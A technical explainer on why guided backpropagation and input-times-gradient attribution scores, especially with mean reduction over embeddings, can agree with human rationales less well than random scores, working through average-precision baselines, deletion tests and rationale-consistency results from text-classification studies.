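# Why guided backpropagation and input-times-gradient scores can do worse than random ones

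## How gradient methods score an input and how the scores are tested

A neural network that classifies photographs or sentences computes a number for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest number. The computation takes thousands or millions of small steps, and reading through them tells a person very little about why the network classified a particular photograph as "cat". Attribution methods try to explain this by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, an attribution score, which is a number meant to represent that part's importance to one output of the network.

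A large family of these methods starts from the gradient, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Software for training networks already computes derivatives, so an explanation takes only about one extra backward pass through the network. The simplest method uses the derivatives as they are. Input times gradient and guided backpropagation modify them, and there were reasonable arguments that each would be an improvement. Yet in some published tests, both agree with human judgement less well than random numbers do. The reason depends on what each method computes and what each test measures.

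### The three methods

Write S(x) for the network's raw score for one class, before the last step that converts scores into probabilities, and x₁, …, xₙ for the numbers that make up the input. The plain gradient, which the literature also calls saliency, scores input i by

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed using derivatives to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on an image classifier's score for one class. In a linear model S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives gᵢ of the score with respect to each pixel. Each pixel's score in their maps is the absolute value of its derivative, or the largest absolute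 value among its three channels if the image is in colour. They also used the maps to locate objects, although the network had never been trained on object positions. This method had 46.4% error in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on positions.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value itself:

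rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Gradient maps of images look noisy, and Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just a Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input improves them substantially. They also pointed out that the product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if input i went to zero, whereas the plain gradient describes only the effect of a very small change.

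Guided backpropagation changes the derivative itself. Most of the networks in question contain ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Let z be the value that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and R the gradient that arrives at it from above on the way back. The two rules for what the unit hands further down are:

- plain gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

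*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the second rule to picture what the higher layers of an image network respond to, rather than to score words. The network had no max-pooling (a common step that keeps only the largest value in each small region), and an older technique, the deconvolutional network, failed to produce sharp pictures from it. The older technique checks only whether R is positive, and checking z as well gave clean pictures. The extra condition stops the signal from every unit that lowers the activation being visualised. The paper states that the result is not a true gradient. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of the attribution library Captum, still notes that the method came out of work on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and that people mostly use it there.

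A network small enough to do by hand puts the three side by side. Take two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the output

S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first unit has the value 4, the second 2, and the third 0, so S = 8 − 6 = 2. In the backward pass, the first unit contributes a gradient of 2 to each input, and the second contributes −3 to x₁ and +3 to x₂. The third contributes nothing under either rule because its input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the second unit because the gradient reaching it from above is −3.

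| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | 5 |
| Input times gradient | −3 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 |

Raising x₁ lowers this output, and guided backpropagation still gives x₁ a positive score, level with x₂.

### Why multiplying by the input looked right

The best case for input times gradient comes from linear models, where it is simply correct. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example about money. A model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

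C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The plain gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar would add more to the predicted capital if it went into the second. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000. The first investment supplies 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 of this, and the second supplies 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. These two products are the input-times-gradient scores. They add up to the prediction, so they are the scores to use when explaining why it came out at $115,000. They rank the investments in the opposite order from the gradient.

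Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer local and the second global, and they prove that input times gradient coincides with several more elaborate global methods on a linear model. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) point out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation instead reduces to the plain gradient on a linear model, because the two methods differ only at ReLUs and a linear model has none.

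Part of the linear argument also holds for deep networks. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and with that pattern held fixed the whole network is a linear function. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016), Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved that the products therefore add up exactly to the output in a network with only ReLUs and max-pooling, if the constant terms (biases) are counted as inputs. The toy network above has no biases, and its products sum to the output (−3 + 5 = 2). But a correct total does not guarantee that each input's share is correct, and Kindermans and colleagues warn that the decomposition assumes data free of noise and distracting patterns.

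In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) count it as an advantage that multiplying the gradient by the input uses the input's sign and strength, but they note that this implicitly compares the input with an input of all zeros. The comparison makes sense for white handwritten digits on a black background, where zero is the background, but it is harder to say what zero stands for when the input is words.

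### From hundreds of numbers to one score per word

A network's first layer replaces each word, or piece of a word (a token), with a vector of numbers called an embedding, because the network can't multiply or differentiate words themselves. Gradient methods take derivatives with respect to those numbers. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested the three methods on three kinds of network. Their LSTMs, which process a text one word after another, used vectors of 50 or 100 numbers. Their convolutional networks used 300, and BERT, a pre-trained Transformer, uses 768. A gradient method returns a value for each number in a word's vector, but a reader wants a single score for the word.

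Images pose the same problem on a small scale, with three colour channels per pixel, and there was never a single convention even for those. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Shrikumar and colleagues summed the channels. For text, Atanasova and colleagues used the two most common reductions. With r₁, …, r_d as the values for one word, they are:

- mean reduction: (r₁ + … + r_d) / d
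- L2 reduction: √(r₁² + … + r_d²)

The L2 reduction measures how large the values are and cannot be negative. The mean keeps the sign, so positive and negative values can offset each other. Suppose word A has the four values 0.5, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.4, and word B has 0.1 four times. The mean ranks B higher (0.1 against 0), while the L2 reduction ranks A higher (about 0.91 against 0.2).

For input times gradient, the linear argument supports using the mean. In a linear model, a word's total contribution is the sum of its products. The mean divides that sum by the same constant for every word, so it ranks words by their exact contributions. No comparable argument supports the L2 reduction, yet the poor published results are mainly for the mean.

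### What counts as a good score

There is no ground truth for how much each word mattered to a network, so researchers use substitutes, most commonly human rationales. A human rationale is the set of words that annotators marked as the evidence for a label. For example, one item in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, pairs an adult who "holds a stick" with an adult who is walking away "empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the annotators marked exactly those two phrases. Each marked word gets a 1 and every other word gets a 0, and good attribution scores should rank the marked words highest.

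Agreement of this kind is called plausibility, whereas faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the network relied on. Scores can have one without the other. For example, a classifier of film reviews might learn to treat one director's name as a sign of a bad film. A faithful method would give the name the highest score, but annotators would have marked words like "dull" and "endless", so the method would do badly on plausibility even though it had correctly identified what the network used. Ancona and colleagues describe the same bias in judging explanations by eye, where people favour those closest to what they already expected. Atanasova and colleagues also accept this limit. They treat agreement with human rationales as a sign that users will find an explanation comprehensible, and they found that networks with high faithfulness results did not necessarily have high agreement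 with humans.

The usual check on faithfulness is the deletion test, in which the experimenter masks the highest-scored words first and measures how fast the network's performance falls. The fall is steep if the highest-scored words are the ones the network needed. Atanasova and colleagues masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% and summarised each performance curve by the area under it, so a smaller area indicates more faithful scores. The chance level depends on the network and the task, so the experimenter has to measure it by masking words in random order. For plausibility, the chance level can be calculated without an experiment.

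### Average precision, and what chance achieves

The standard plausibility measure comes from the evaluation of search engines. Sort the words of a text from the highest attribution score to the lowest. Go down the list, and at each rationale word compute the precision, which is the share of rationale words among all the words so far. The average of these values is the average precision (AP) of that text. If the m rationale words stand at ranks n₁ < n₂ < … < nₘ, then

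AP = (1/m) · (1/n₁ + 2/n₂ + … + m/nₘ)

If a six-word text has rationale words at ranks 2 and 5, the precisions at those ranks are 1/2 and 2/5, and the average precision (AP) is their mean, 0.45. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all texts in the test set.

To tell whether 0.45 is better than guessing, we need the expected score of a random ranking, which is higher than 2/6 (0.333), the share of the six words that belong to the rationale. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) found that researchers routinely assume the two are equal and showed that this is wrong, most of all for short lists. For five items, two of them relevant, the expected score is 0.593 rather than 0.40.

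The error is easy to see one rank at a time. AP counts precision only at ranks where a rationale word stands, and that word always counts itself. At rank 1 the precision is then certain to be 1. At rank 2 it is 1/2 for the word itself, plus another 1/2 if the other rationale word happens to stand above it. The chance of that is 1 in 5, which makes 0.6 on average. The same reasoning for every rank gives:

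| Rank of a rationale word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected precision there | 1 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.333 |

A random ranking is equally likely to put a rationale word at each of the six ranks, so the expected AP is the average of the row, 3.16 / 6 = 0.527. The naive 0.333 appears only at the last rank. The ranking with an AP of 0.45 is a little worse than the average random ranking.

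Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive a closed formula. For a full ranking of N words with m in the rationale it becomes

expected AP = (1/N) · [ N·(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H·(N − m)/(N − 1) ], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With N = 6 and m = 2, H is 2.45, and the formula gives (1.2 + 1.96) / 6, again 0.527.

On real data, the baseline varies widely between datasets. Atanasova and colleagues measured it using random scores on e-SNLI, film reviews and sentiment-labelled tweets. The table lists their measurements alongside the share of rationale tokens and the formula's value for a text of average length.

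| Dataset | Tokens per text | Rationale tokens | Share | Formula | Measured random MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.079 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.573 |

The small remaining gaps probably arise because the texts vary in length and in the size of their rationales, which a single average text cannot capture. A MAP score is almost meaningless without its baseline, since 0.35 would be very good on the film reviews, fairly good on e-SNLI and poor on the tweets.

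The AP of random scores also varies widely on a single text. Two rationale words can occupy six ranks in 15 ways, 9 of which give an AP below the expected 0.527, and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Averaging removes most of this variation. The MAP of random scores would typically differ from its expected value by 0.02 over 100 such texts and by 0.002 over 10,000 (e-SNLI's test set has 9,824). On a test set of that size, chance does not explain a MAP several hundredths below the baseline.

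### At chance, below chance, and negative

People tend to run three kinds of bad result together under "worse than random", and they call for different explanations.

A MAP at the random baseline means that the ranking contains no information about the rationale that this measure can detect. Scores would produce this result if they were pure noise, or if they tracked something real about the network that was unrelated to what annotators marked.

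Noise cannot produce a MAP clearly below the baseline on a large test set, so something must be systematically pushing rationale words away from the top. We cannot tell from a low MAP alone whether a method ranks the evidence last or in the middle, and flipping the ranking would not fix the second problem. In the six-word text, rationale words at ranks 5 and 6 give an AP of 0.267, and flipping the list moves them to ranks 1 and 2, which raises the AP to 1. Rationale words at ranks 3 and 4 give an AP of 0.417, also below chance, but they are still at ranks 3 and 4 after the list is flipped.

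MAP cannot be negative because it averages precisions. With a full ranking it cannot even reach zero, and the worst possible AP in the six-word case is 0.267. Any negative result in this literature must therefore come from another measure, usually a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and has a chance level of 0. The most important one here is what Atanasova and colleagues call rationale consistency, which uses no human rationales despite its name. They feed the same text to two networks with the same design but different weights, then measure how much the networks' internal activations differ and how much their attribution scores differ. Some of the networks are trained and others still have their random starting weights, so some pairs are similar inside and others are not. Across the texts, they then compute Spearman's correlation, which checks whether the two differences rise and fall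 in the same order. If attribution scores reflect what happens inside a network, pairs with very different activations should also get very different scores, and the correlation should be positive. A negative value means that the scores tended to be more alike where the activations were further apart. This is a problem with faithfulness, and it can occur in a method whose MAP is well above chance.

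## What the text-classification experiments found

Atanasova and colleagues found both MAP below the random baseline and negative correlations in a single set of experiments. Their classifiers decided whether the second sentence of an e-SNLI pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. They also classified film reviews as positive or negative, and tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Atanasova and colleagues trained each kind of network five times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

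BERT was the best classifier on every dataset, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.89 on e-SNLI, 0.86 on film reviews and 0.78 on tweets. The convolutional network (CNN) and the LSTM scored between 0.73 and 0.79 everywhere except on film reviews, where the LSTM scored only 0.57. Untrained networks score 0.33 to 0.36 on film reviews, so the LSTM had learned little about them, and its attribution scores there are weaker evidence.

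The experiments compared nine variants of attribution methods. Six were the plain gradient, input times gradient and guided backpropagation, each with the mean and the L2 reduction. The other three don't use gradients. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with zeros and records how the output changes. Shapley value sampling averages a word's effect over many random combinations of the other words, and LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one text. For the comparison with annotators, all scores were computed for the correct class, even when the network had predicted a different one.

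### Agreement with the annotators

The table gives the MAP for each network and dataset, with results below random in bold.

| Network | Dataset | Random | Plain gradient, mean | Input times gradient, mean | Input times gradient, L2 | Guided backprop., mean | Guided backprop., L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.600 | 0.435 | 0.580 | **0.269** | 0.600 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.113 | **0.076** | 0.114 |
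| CNN | Tweets | 0.573 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 0.774 | **0.501** | 0.815 |
| LSTM | e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.502 | 0.364 | 0.511 | 0.333 | 0.502 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.109 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 0.573 | 0.710 | **0.570** | 0.697 | **0.527** | 0.711 |
| BERT | e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.614 | 0.356 | 0.624 | 0.340 | 0.615 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.109 | 0.189 |
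| BERT | Tweets | 0.573 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.774 | 0.589 | 0.726 |

Only these five of the 81 results, which cover nine methods on nine combinations of network and dataset, are below random. All five use the mean reduction, and four are for guided backpropagation.

Three of the five shortfalls against the random baseline are solid. On the CNN, guided backpropagation falls short by 0.028 on e-SNLI and 0.072 on tweets, with standard deviations across the five networks of 0.001 and 0.006. On the LSTM, it falls short by 0.046 on tweets, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The film-review result is much weaker because the gap is 0.003 and the test set has only 199 reviews. Input times gradient also falls short by 0.003 in its one bad case, but the standard deviation there is 0.010, so it is at chance rather than below it.

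With the mean reduction on BERT, neither guided backpropagation nor input times gradient scores below random, but both score much closer to random than to their own L2 versions. On e-SNLI, they improve on random by less than a fifth as much as the L2 versions do. Averaging does not hurt the plain gradient on any network, and it slightly helps input times gradient in one case, the CNN on film reviews (0.121 against 0.113). The L2 version of guided backpropagation matches the plain gradient almost everywhere, which is strange for a method that is supposed to alter the gradient.

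Atanasova and colleagues also computed the scores on untrained networks. With averaged guided backpropagation, the untrained CNN gets 0.299 on e-SNLI and 0.573 on tweets, which is chance level. After training, it gets 0.269 and 0.501, so whatever pushes the marked words down the CNN's ranking arises during training.

Scores can also fall below the random baseline for other reasons. With the L2 reduction, the plain gradient of an untrained BERT has a MAP of 0.255 on e-SNLI and 0.498 on tweets, both well below random, although this network has learned nothing about either task. The same scores from an untrained LSTM reach 0.410 on e-SNLI, far above random. Presumably these scores depend on something like a word's position or the size of its embedding, which happens to be related to what annotators mark. A MAP below chance therefore doesn't show that a method has found the network's evidence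 and ranked it in reverse.

### The authors' conjecture

Atanasova and colleagues noticed that the averaged versions of the two methods had some of the worst results in the study. They suggested, without testing this, that the average includes so many values that "the mean smooths out any differences". They added that the L2 reduction amplifies the large and small values in a word's vector.

The paper's results fit this explanation only in part. Smoothing should do the most damage where each word has the most values, but BERT, with 768 per word, never falls below random, while the LSTM, which has the shortest vectors of the three models, does so twice on tweets. Lost information alone also couldn't push a ranking down to 0.501 when a random ranking scores 0.573. And smoothing should hurt the plain gradient too, since it is averaged over just as many values.

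### The deletion test

A low MAP could simply mean that the network relied on different words from the ones people marked. The deletion test checks for this possibility. The next table gives the area under the performance curve. Lower is better, and bold again marks results worse than random.

| Network | Dataset | Random | Input times gradient, mean | Guided backprop., mean | Input times gradient, L2 | Shapley sampling | LIME | Occlusion |
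|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | e-SNLI | 56.1 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 31.6 | 51.8 | **56.2** | 54.3 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 49.3 | **62.1** | **67.0** | 49.2 | **59.7** | **59.1** | **59.9** |
| CNN | Tweets | 56.5 | **64.5** | 44.9 | 35.9 | **64.7** | **65.8** | **61.2** |
| LSTM | e-SNLI | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 49.3 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
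| LSTM | Tweets | 56.5 | 48.7 | 43.7 | 36.8 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 48.7 |
| BERT | e-SNLI | 56.1 | **57.0** | 53.4 | 37.1 | 56.1 | 48.1 | 55.2 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 49.3 | **64.5** | **67.7** | **50.2** | **65.8** | **59.0** | **69.0** |
| BERT | Tweets | 56.5 | 55.5 | **57.6** | 37.0 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 52.2 |

With the mean reduction, input times gradient does worse than random in four cases and guided backpropagation in three. In two of those seven cases, both on BERT, the difference is within the variation between networks (57.0 against 56.1 on e-SNLI, and 57.6 against 56.5 on tweets). The three methods that use no gradients do worse than random about as often, with LIME doing so in four cases and Shapley sampling and occlusion in three each.

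Most of the bad results come from film reviews. With the CNN and BERT, Shapley sampling, LIME, occlusion and the two averaged methods all score about ten points or more worse than random, while the plain gradient and the L2 versions are within a point of random. No method does appreciably better than masking words at random, so the fault may well lie in the test.

The CNN's results on tweets are more informative because the two measures disagree there in both directions. Averaged guided backpropagation agrees with annotators far less than random scores do (0.501 against 0.573), yet masking its top words hurts the network much more than masking random ones (44.9 against 56.5). It does the same on e-SNLI. Input times gradient agrees with annotators on tweets well above the random level (0.736), but masking its top words hurts the network much less than masking random ones (64.5). So guided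 backpropagation's scores on the CNN pick out words the network relies on better than random scores do, but these aren't the words that people marked.

### Rationale consistency

The negative correlations come from the rationale consistency test, where "rationale" means the network's internal activity, not human annotations. The study did not find that either method correlated negatively with human judgement, though the name makes it easy to confuse these results with the MAP results, which measure agreement with humans.

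Atanasova and colleagues measured how differently two networks processed a text by averaging the absolute differences between their activations over layers and units. For the LSTM, they used only the final output activation, because texts of different lengths produce different numbers of activations. They measured the distance between the two networks' attribution scores for the correct class in the same way, then correlated the two lists of distances.

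If dₖ is the difference between the two ranks of case k, and there are n cases without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n·(n² − 1))

Suppose four cases have activation distances ranked 1, 2, 3, 4. If their score distances rank 2, 1, 4, 3, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.6. If they rank 4, 3, 1, 2, the sum is 18 and ρ is −0.8.

| Network | Dataset | Random | Input times gradient, mean | Input times gradient, L2 | Guided backprop., mean | Guided backprop., L2 |
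|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | e-SNLI | −0.003 | 0.136 | 0.816 | 0.160 | 0.819 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 0.426 | 0.331 | 0.585 | 0.373 | 0.578 |
| CNN | Tweets | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.495 | 0.173 | 0.498 |
| LSTM | e-SNLI | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.664 | 0.144 | 0.663 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 0.002 | −0.032 | 0.133 | 0.122 | 0.139 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 0.010 | 0.385 | 0.604 | 0.295 | 0.598 |
| BERT | e-SNLI | −0.004 | −0.102 | 0.311 | 0.064 | 0.297 |
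| BERT | Film reviews | −0.035 | 0.426 | 0.397 | −0.083 | 0.409 |
| BERT | Tweets | 0.003 | −0.010 | 0.292 | −0.005 | 0.293 |

Five of the averaged results are negative, but three of them are too close to zero to mean anything. That leaves −0.102 for input times gradient on e-SNLI and −0.083 for guided backpropagation on film reviews, both on BERT. (The random baseline of 0.426 for the CNN on film reviews should be near zero, so that row needs separate scrutiny.)

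The p-values for the two clear cases, 2 × 10⁻²⁰² for e-SNLI and 0.0004 for film reviews, overstate the certainty because the comparisons behind them are far from independent. The p-values imply about 88,000 comparisons for e-SNLI and 1,800 for film reviews, or roughly nine pairs of networks per text, and the same few networks recur throughout. The effects are also small. At a correlation of −0.102, the order of one list accounts for about 1% of the variation in the order of the other.

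Neither method's correlation has a consistent sign. On BERT, averaged input times gradient goes from −0.102 on e-SNLI to 0.426 on film reviews, where it has the highest correlation of all nine methods. The L2 version has a higher correlation than the averaged version in every row except BERT on film reviews. Rationale consistency has not become a standard measure. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) builds on four other properties that it calls "widely employed": faithfulness, agreement with human annotations, simulatability and complexity.

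Atanasova and colleagues also ran a related check that compares two texts on one network instead of one text on two networks. Other methods had much more negative correlations in this check, including −0.428 for Shapley sampling and −0.357 for occlusion, both on the CNN with film reviews. Negative correlations are therefore not unique to guided backpropagation and input times gradient.

### Where averaging works, and the overall verdict

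Averaged input times gradient did very well on one measure, which tested whether attribution scores could predict the network's confidence. For each text, Atanasova and colleagues took the difference between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes, summed it over the words, and predicted the confidence from the total. On the CNN, averaged input times gradient had the smallest error of all nine methods on film reviews (0.071) and tweets (0.090). The other gradient versions had errors of about 0.13 on reviews and 0.115 on tweets.

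We would expect this from the linear argument. This CNN has only ReLUs and max-pooling, so the result of Kindermans and colleagues applies to it, and the products add up to the class score apart from the biases. Taking the mean preserves that total, but the L2 reduction loses it. The advantage disappears on BERT, which is a different kind of network. Averaged input times gradient can therefore be accurate about the total while ranking the individual words badly.

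Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1, averaged them, and concluded that gradient-based explanations were the best for all three networks and all three tasks. A gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of network and task, and LIME came first in the other two. However, the gradient methods' results depended on the reduction used. All seven winners used the L2 reduction, four of them with input times gradient and one with guided backpropagation. On film reviews with the mean reduction, input times gradient had a lower average than random scores on BERT, and guided backpropagation had a lower average than random scores on both BERT and the CNN.

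### Later comparisons with human rationales

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both methods and a random baseline against human rationales, so the below-random results still lack a direct replication, although several studies come close.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compared eight methods on film reviews, using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. On the area under the precision-recall curve, their closest measure to MAP, input times gradient and guided backpropagation both scored 0.250, the plain gradient 0.256, and the best method, SHAP, 0.290. Seven of the eight methods scored between 0.244 and 0.256. Because the comparison included no random scores, those seven could all be equally good or all be close to chance. The baseline of 0.079 from the earlier study doesn't show which, because even the weakest of the eight scored above that study's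 best film-review result (0.193), so the chance level has probably changed too.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) includes a random baseline in its tests of thirteen existing methods on BERT, which cover hate speech, film sentiment and grammatical errors. The baseline marks each word as important with a probability equal to the share of important words in the training data. But the thirteen methods don't include guided backpropagation or input times gradient.

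In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier to bring its input-times-gradient scores closer to the human marks, which gave the method an advantage. They did the same with three other methods. On English posts, the top-scored words overlapped with the marked ones by 0.21 (words in both sets divided by words in either), the same as for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. On posts that mix Hindi and English, the overlap was only 0.07, the lowest of the four methods. Yet removing those top-scored words reduced the classifier's confidence by 0.68, the largest drop of the four. Here again, the scores picked out words that the classifier relied on but people had not marked. Without a random baseline, though, we can't tell whether 0.07 is below chance.

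The clearest later result in favour of input times gradient comes from Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024). *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* used hospital discharge summaries in which annotators had marked the evidence for each medical code. Over ten training runs of the standard model, the five tokens that input times gradient scored highest contained on average 36.9% of the marked evidence. The main comparison doesn't include random scores, but five tokens drawn at random from a text of N tokens would contain on average 5/N of the evidence. That is 0.5% for a text of 1,000 tokens, and these records can run to thousands of words. Input times gradient is therefore far above chance on this task. However, Edin and colleagues used the L2 reduction, and that version had never fallen below random on agreement with annotators in the earlier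 experiments either.

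## The explanation from signs: cancellation and negative scores ranked last

All five results below the random baseline used the mean reduction, which keeps the sign of the scores, so the sign may explain the poor results. A strongly negative score means that a word counted heavily against the class. The word was therefore important, but ranking the scores from high to low puts it last. On this explanation, the scores are fine, and the mistake is to treat a signed score as a measure of importance.

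The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a related point about linear models. A black pixel, with value 0, contributes nothing to the output, but it can still be important to the model. Negative contributions raise the same problem. A word that contributes −5 changes the output more than one that contributes +1, so it should rank first in a list of the words that mattered, but last in a list of the words that supported the class.

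### What each reduction measures

Write e = (e₁, …, e_d) for a word's embedding and g = (g₁, …, g_d) for the gradient of the output with respect to it. The mean of input times gradient is

(e₁g₁ + … + e_d g_d) / d = (e · g) / d

The dot product e · g, which estimates the effect of setting the whole embedding to zero, gives the same ranking as the mean because d is the same for every word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of how to evaluate attribution methods on text, defines gradient times input as this dot product and doesn't mention a mean. The dot product therefore has the same problems on BERT as averaged input times gradient, so dividing by the number of dimensions doesn't cause them.

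The mean of a bare gradient is much harder to justify. It describes how the output changes when every coordinate of the embedding rises by the same small amount, a direction that corresponds to nothing in language. Suppose a word has embedding e = (2, 1) and gradient g = (1, 3), so the mean of its gradient is 2. If we multiply the second coordinate of every word's embedding by −1 and flip the matching weights in the next layer, the network's outputs stay the same, but the gradient becomes (1, −3) and its mean becomes −1. A word near the top of the ranking can therefore drop to the bottom. Averaged guided backpropagation has the same problem, because its altered rule acts at the ReLUs, which come after the embedding.

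Turning the axes by 45 degrees, again with a matching change in the next layer, separates all four quantities:

| Quantity for e = (2, 1), g = (1, 3) | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the gradient | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Mean of input times gradient | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| L2 norm of input times gradient | 3.61 | 6.08 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves in any direction, so it measures sensitivity regardless of the choice of axes. The L2 norm of input times gradient does depend on the axes, but it still gave some of the best results in the text experiments, so this dependence doesn't ruin a ranking by itself.

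In BERT, the mean of a gradient can be useless for ranking words. Right after BERT adds up its embeddings, it subtracts the average of each token's coordinates from every one of that token's coordinates. Raising all of them by the same amount therefore does not affect any later computation. If we take the gradient before this subtraction, its mean is exactly zero for every word, so ranking by the mean would only rank rounding errors.

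Atanasova and colleagues also averaged the plain gradient, and it still did well. This seems to contradict the explanation from signs, but their software probably took absolute values first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* mentions earlier work that reduced a word's gradient to its mean absolute value, and Captum's function for the plain gradient returns absolute values by default. A mean of absolute values is the L1 norm divided by d, so we would expect it to rank words much as the L2 norm does. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) compared the two norms of the gradient in a deletion test, and on four datasets the results differed by at most 0.1 points. If the software did take absolute values, the only averaged gradient method that did well was the one without signs, as the explanation predicts.

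Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also provide some direct evidence of cancellation inside words. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, they replaced the weights of an image network and of BERT with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the explanations changed. They used integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input. The image explanations kept the outlines of the picture even when the weights were random, but the text explanations became dissimilar from the originals. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to positive and negative values cancelling when summed over a word's coordinates, and they regard this as an advantage because the explanations then depend more on the network's weights. But they did not measure how much cancels, and scores that were mostly noise would also change when the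 weights change.

### Random signs are not enough

So the mean can misplace important words. The six-word text with two marked words is small enough for us to check whether these errors can make the mean do worse than random scores.

| Positions of the two marked words | Average precision |
|---|---|
| First and second | 1.000 |
| One first, one last | 0.667 |
| Third and fourth | 0.417 |
| Fifth and sixth | 0.267 |
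| Average over random rankings | 0.527 |

Suppose the marked words really are the ones with the strongest effect, but a coin flip decides the sign of each. Each then goes to one end of the ranking. Both land at the top a quarter of the time, both at the bottom a quarter of the time, and they split in the remaining half:

¼ · 1 + ½ · 0.667 + ¼ · 0.267 = 0.65

This is clearly above the random score of 0.527. Ranking a strong word at the top raises average precision more than ranking one at the bottom lowers it, so a method that puts strong words at both ends scores higher than a random ranking. Even if the two words always share a sign, the expected value is 0.633.

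To get below chance, the signs have to be wrong in a consistent direction. If each marked word is positive with probability p, independently of the other, the expected average precision is

(4 + 12p − p²) / 15

which drops below 0.527 only when p is less than about 0.33. In other words, the marked words would have to be negative more than two times out of three.

The same holds for longer texts. For a text of 20 words with 10 marked, roughly the average tweet in Atanasova and colleagues' data, signs assigned by coin flip give an expected 0.72, compared with 0.57 for random scores. Four in five marked words would need a negative sign to bring this down to the 0.50 that averaged guided backpropagation reached on the convolutional network.

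Cancellation can also produce a ranking below chance, but only if it shrinks the marked words' scores more than the rest. It moves a word's score towards zero, and hence the word towards the middle of the ranking. If the ten marked words occupy the ten middle places, the average precision is 0.48, which is also low enough. Ordinary cancellation, however, shrinks every word's score by the same factor. If the d values for a word are typically of size s and have random signs, their sum is typically of size s√d, while the sum of their absolute values is about sd. The factor is therefore √d, or about 28 for BERT's 768 dimensions. A word with larger values still tends to end up further from zero than the others, on one side or the other, which is the case of coin-flip signs again.

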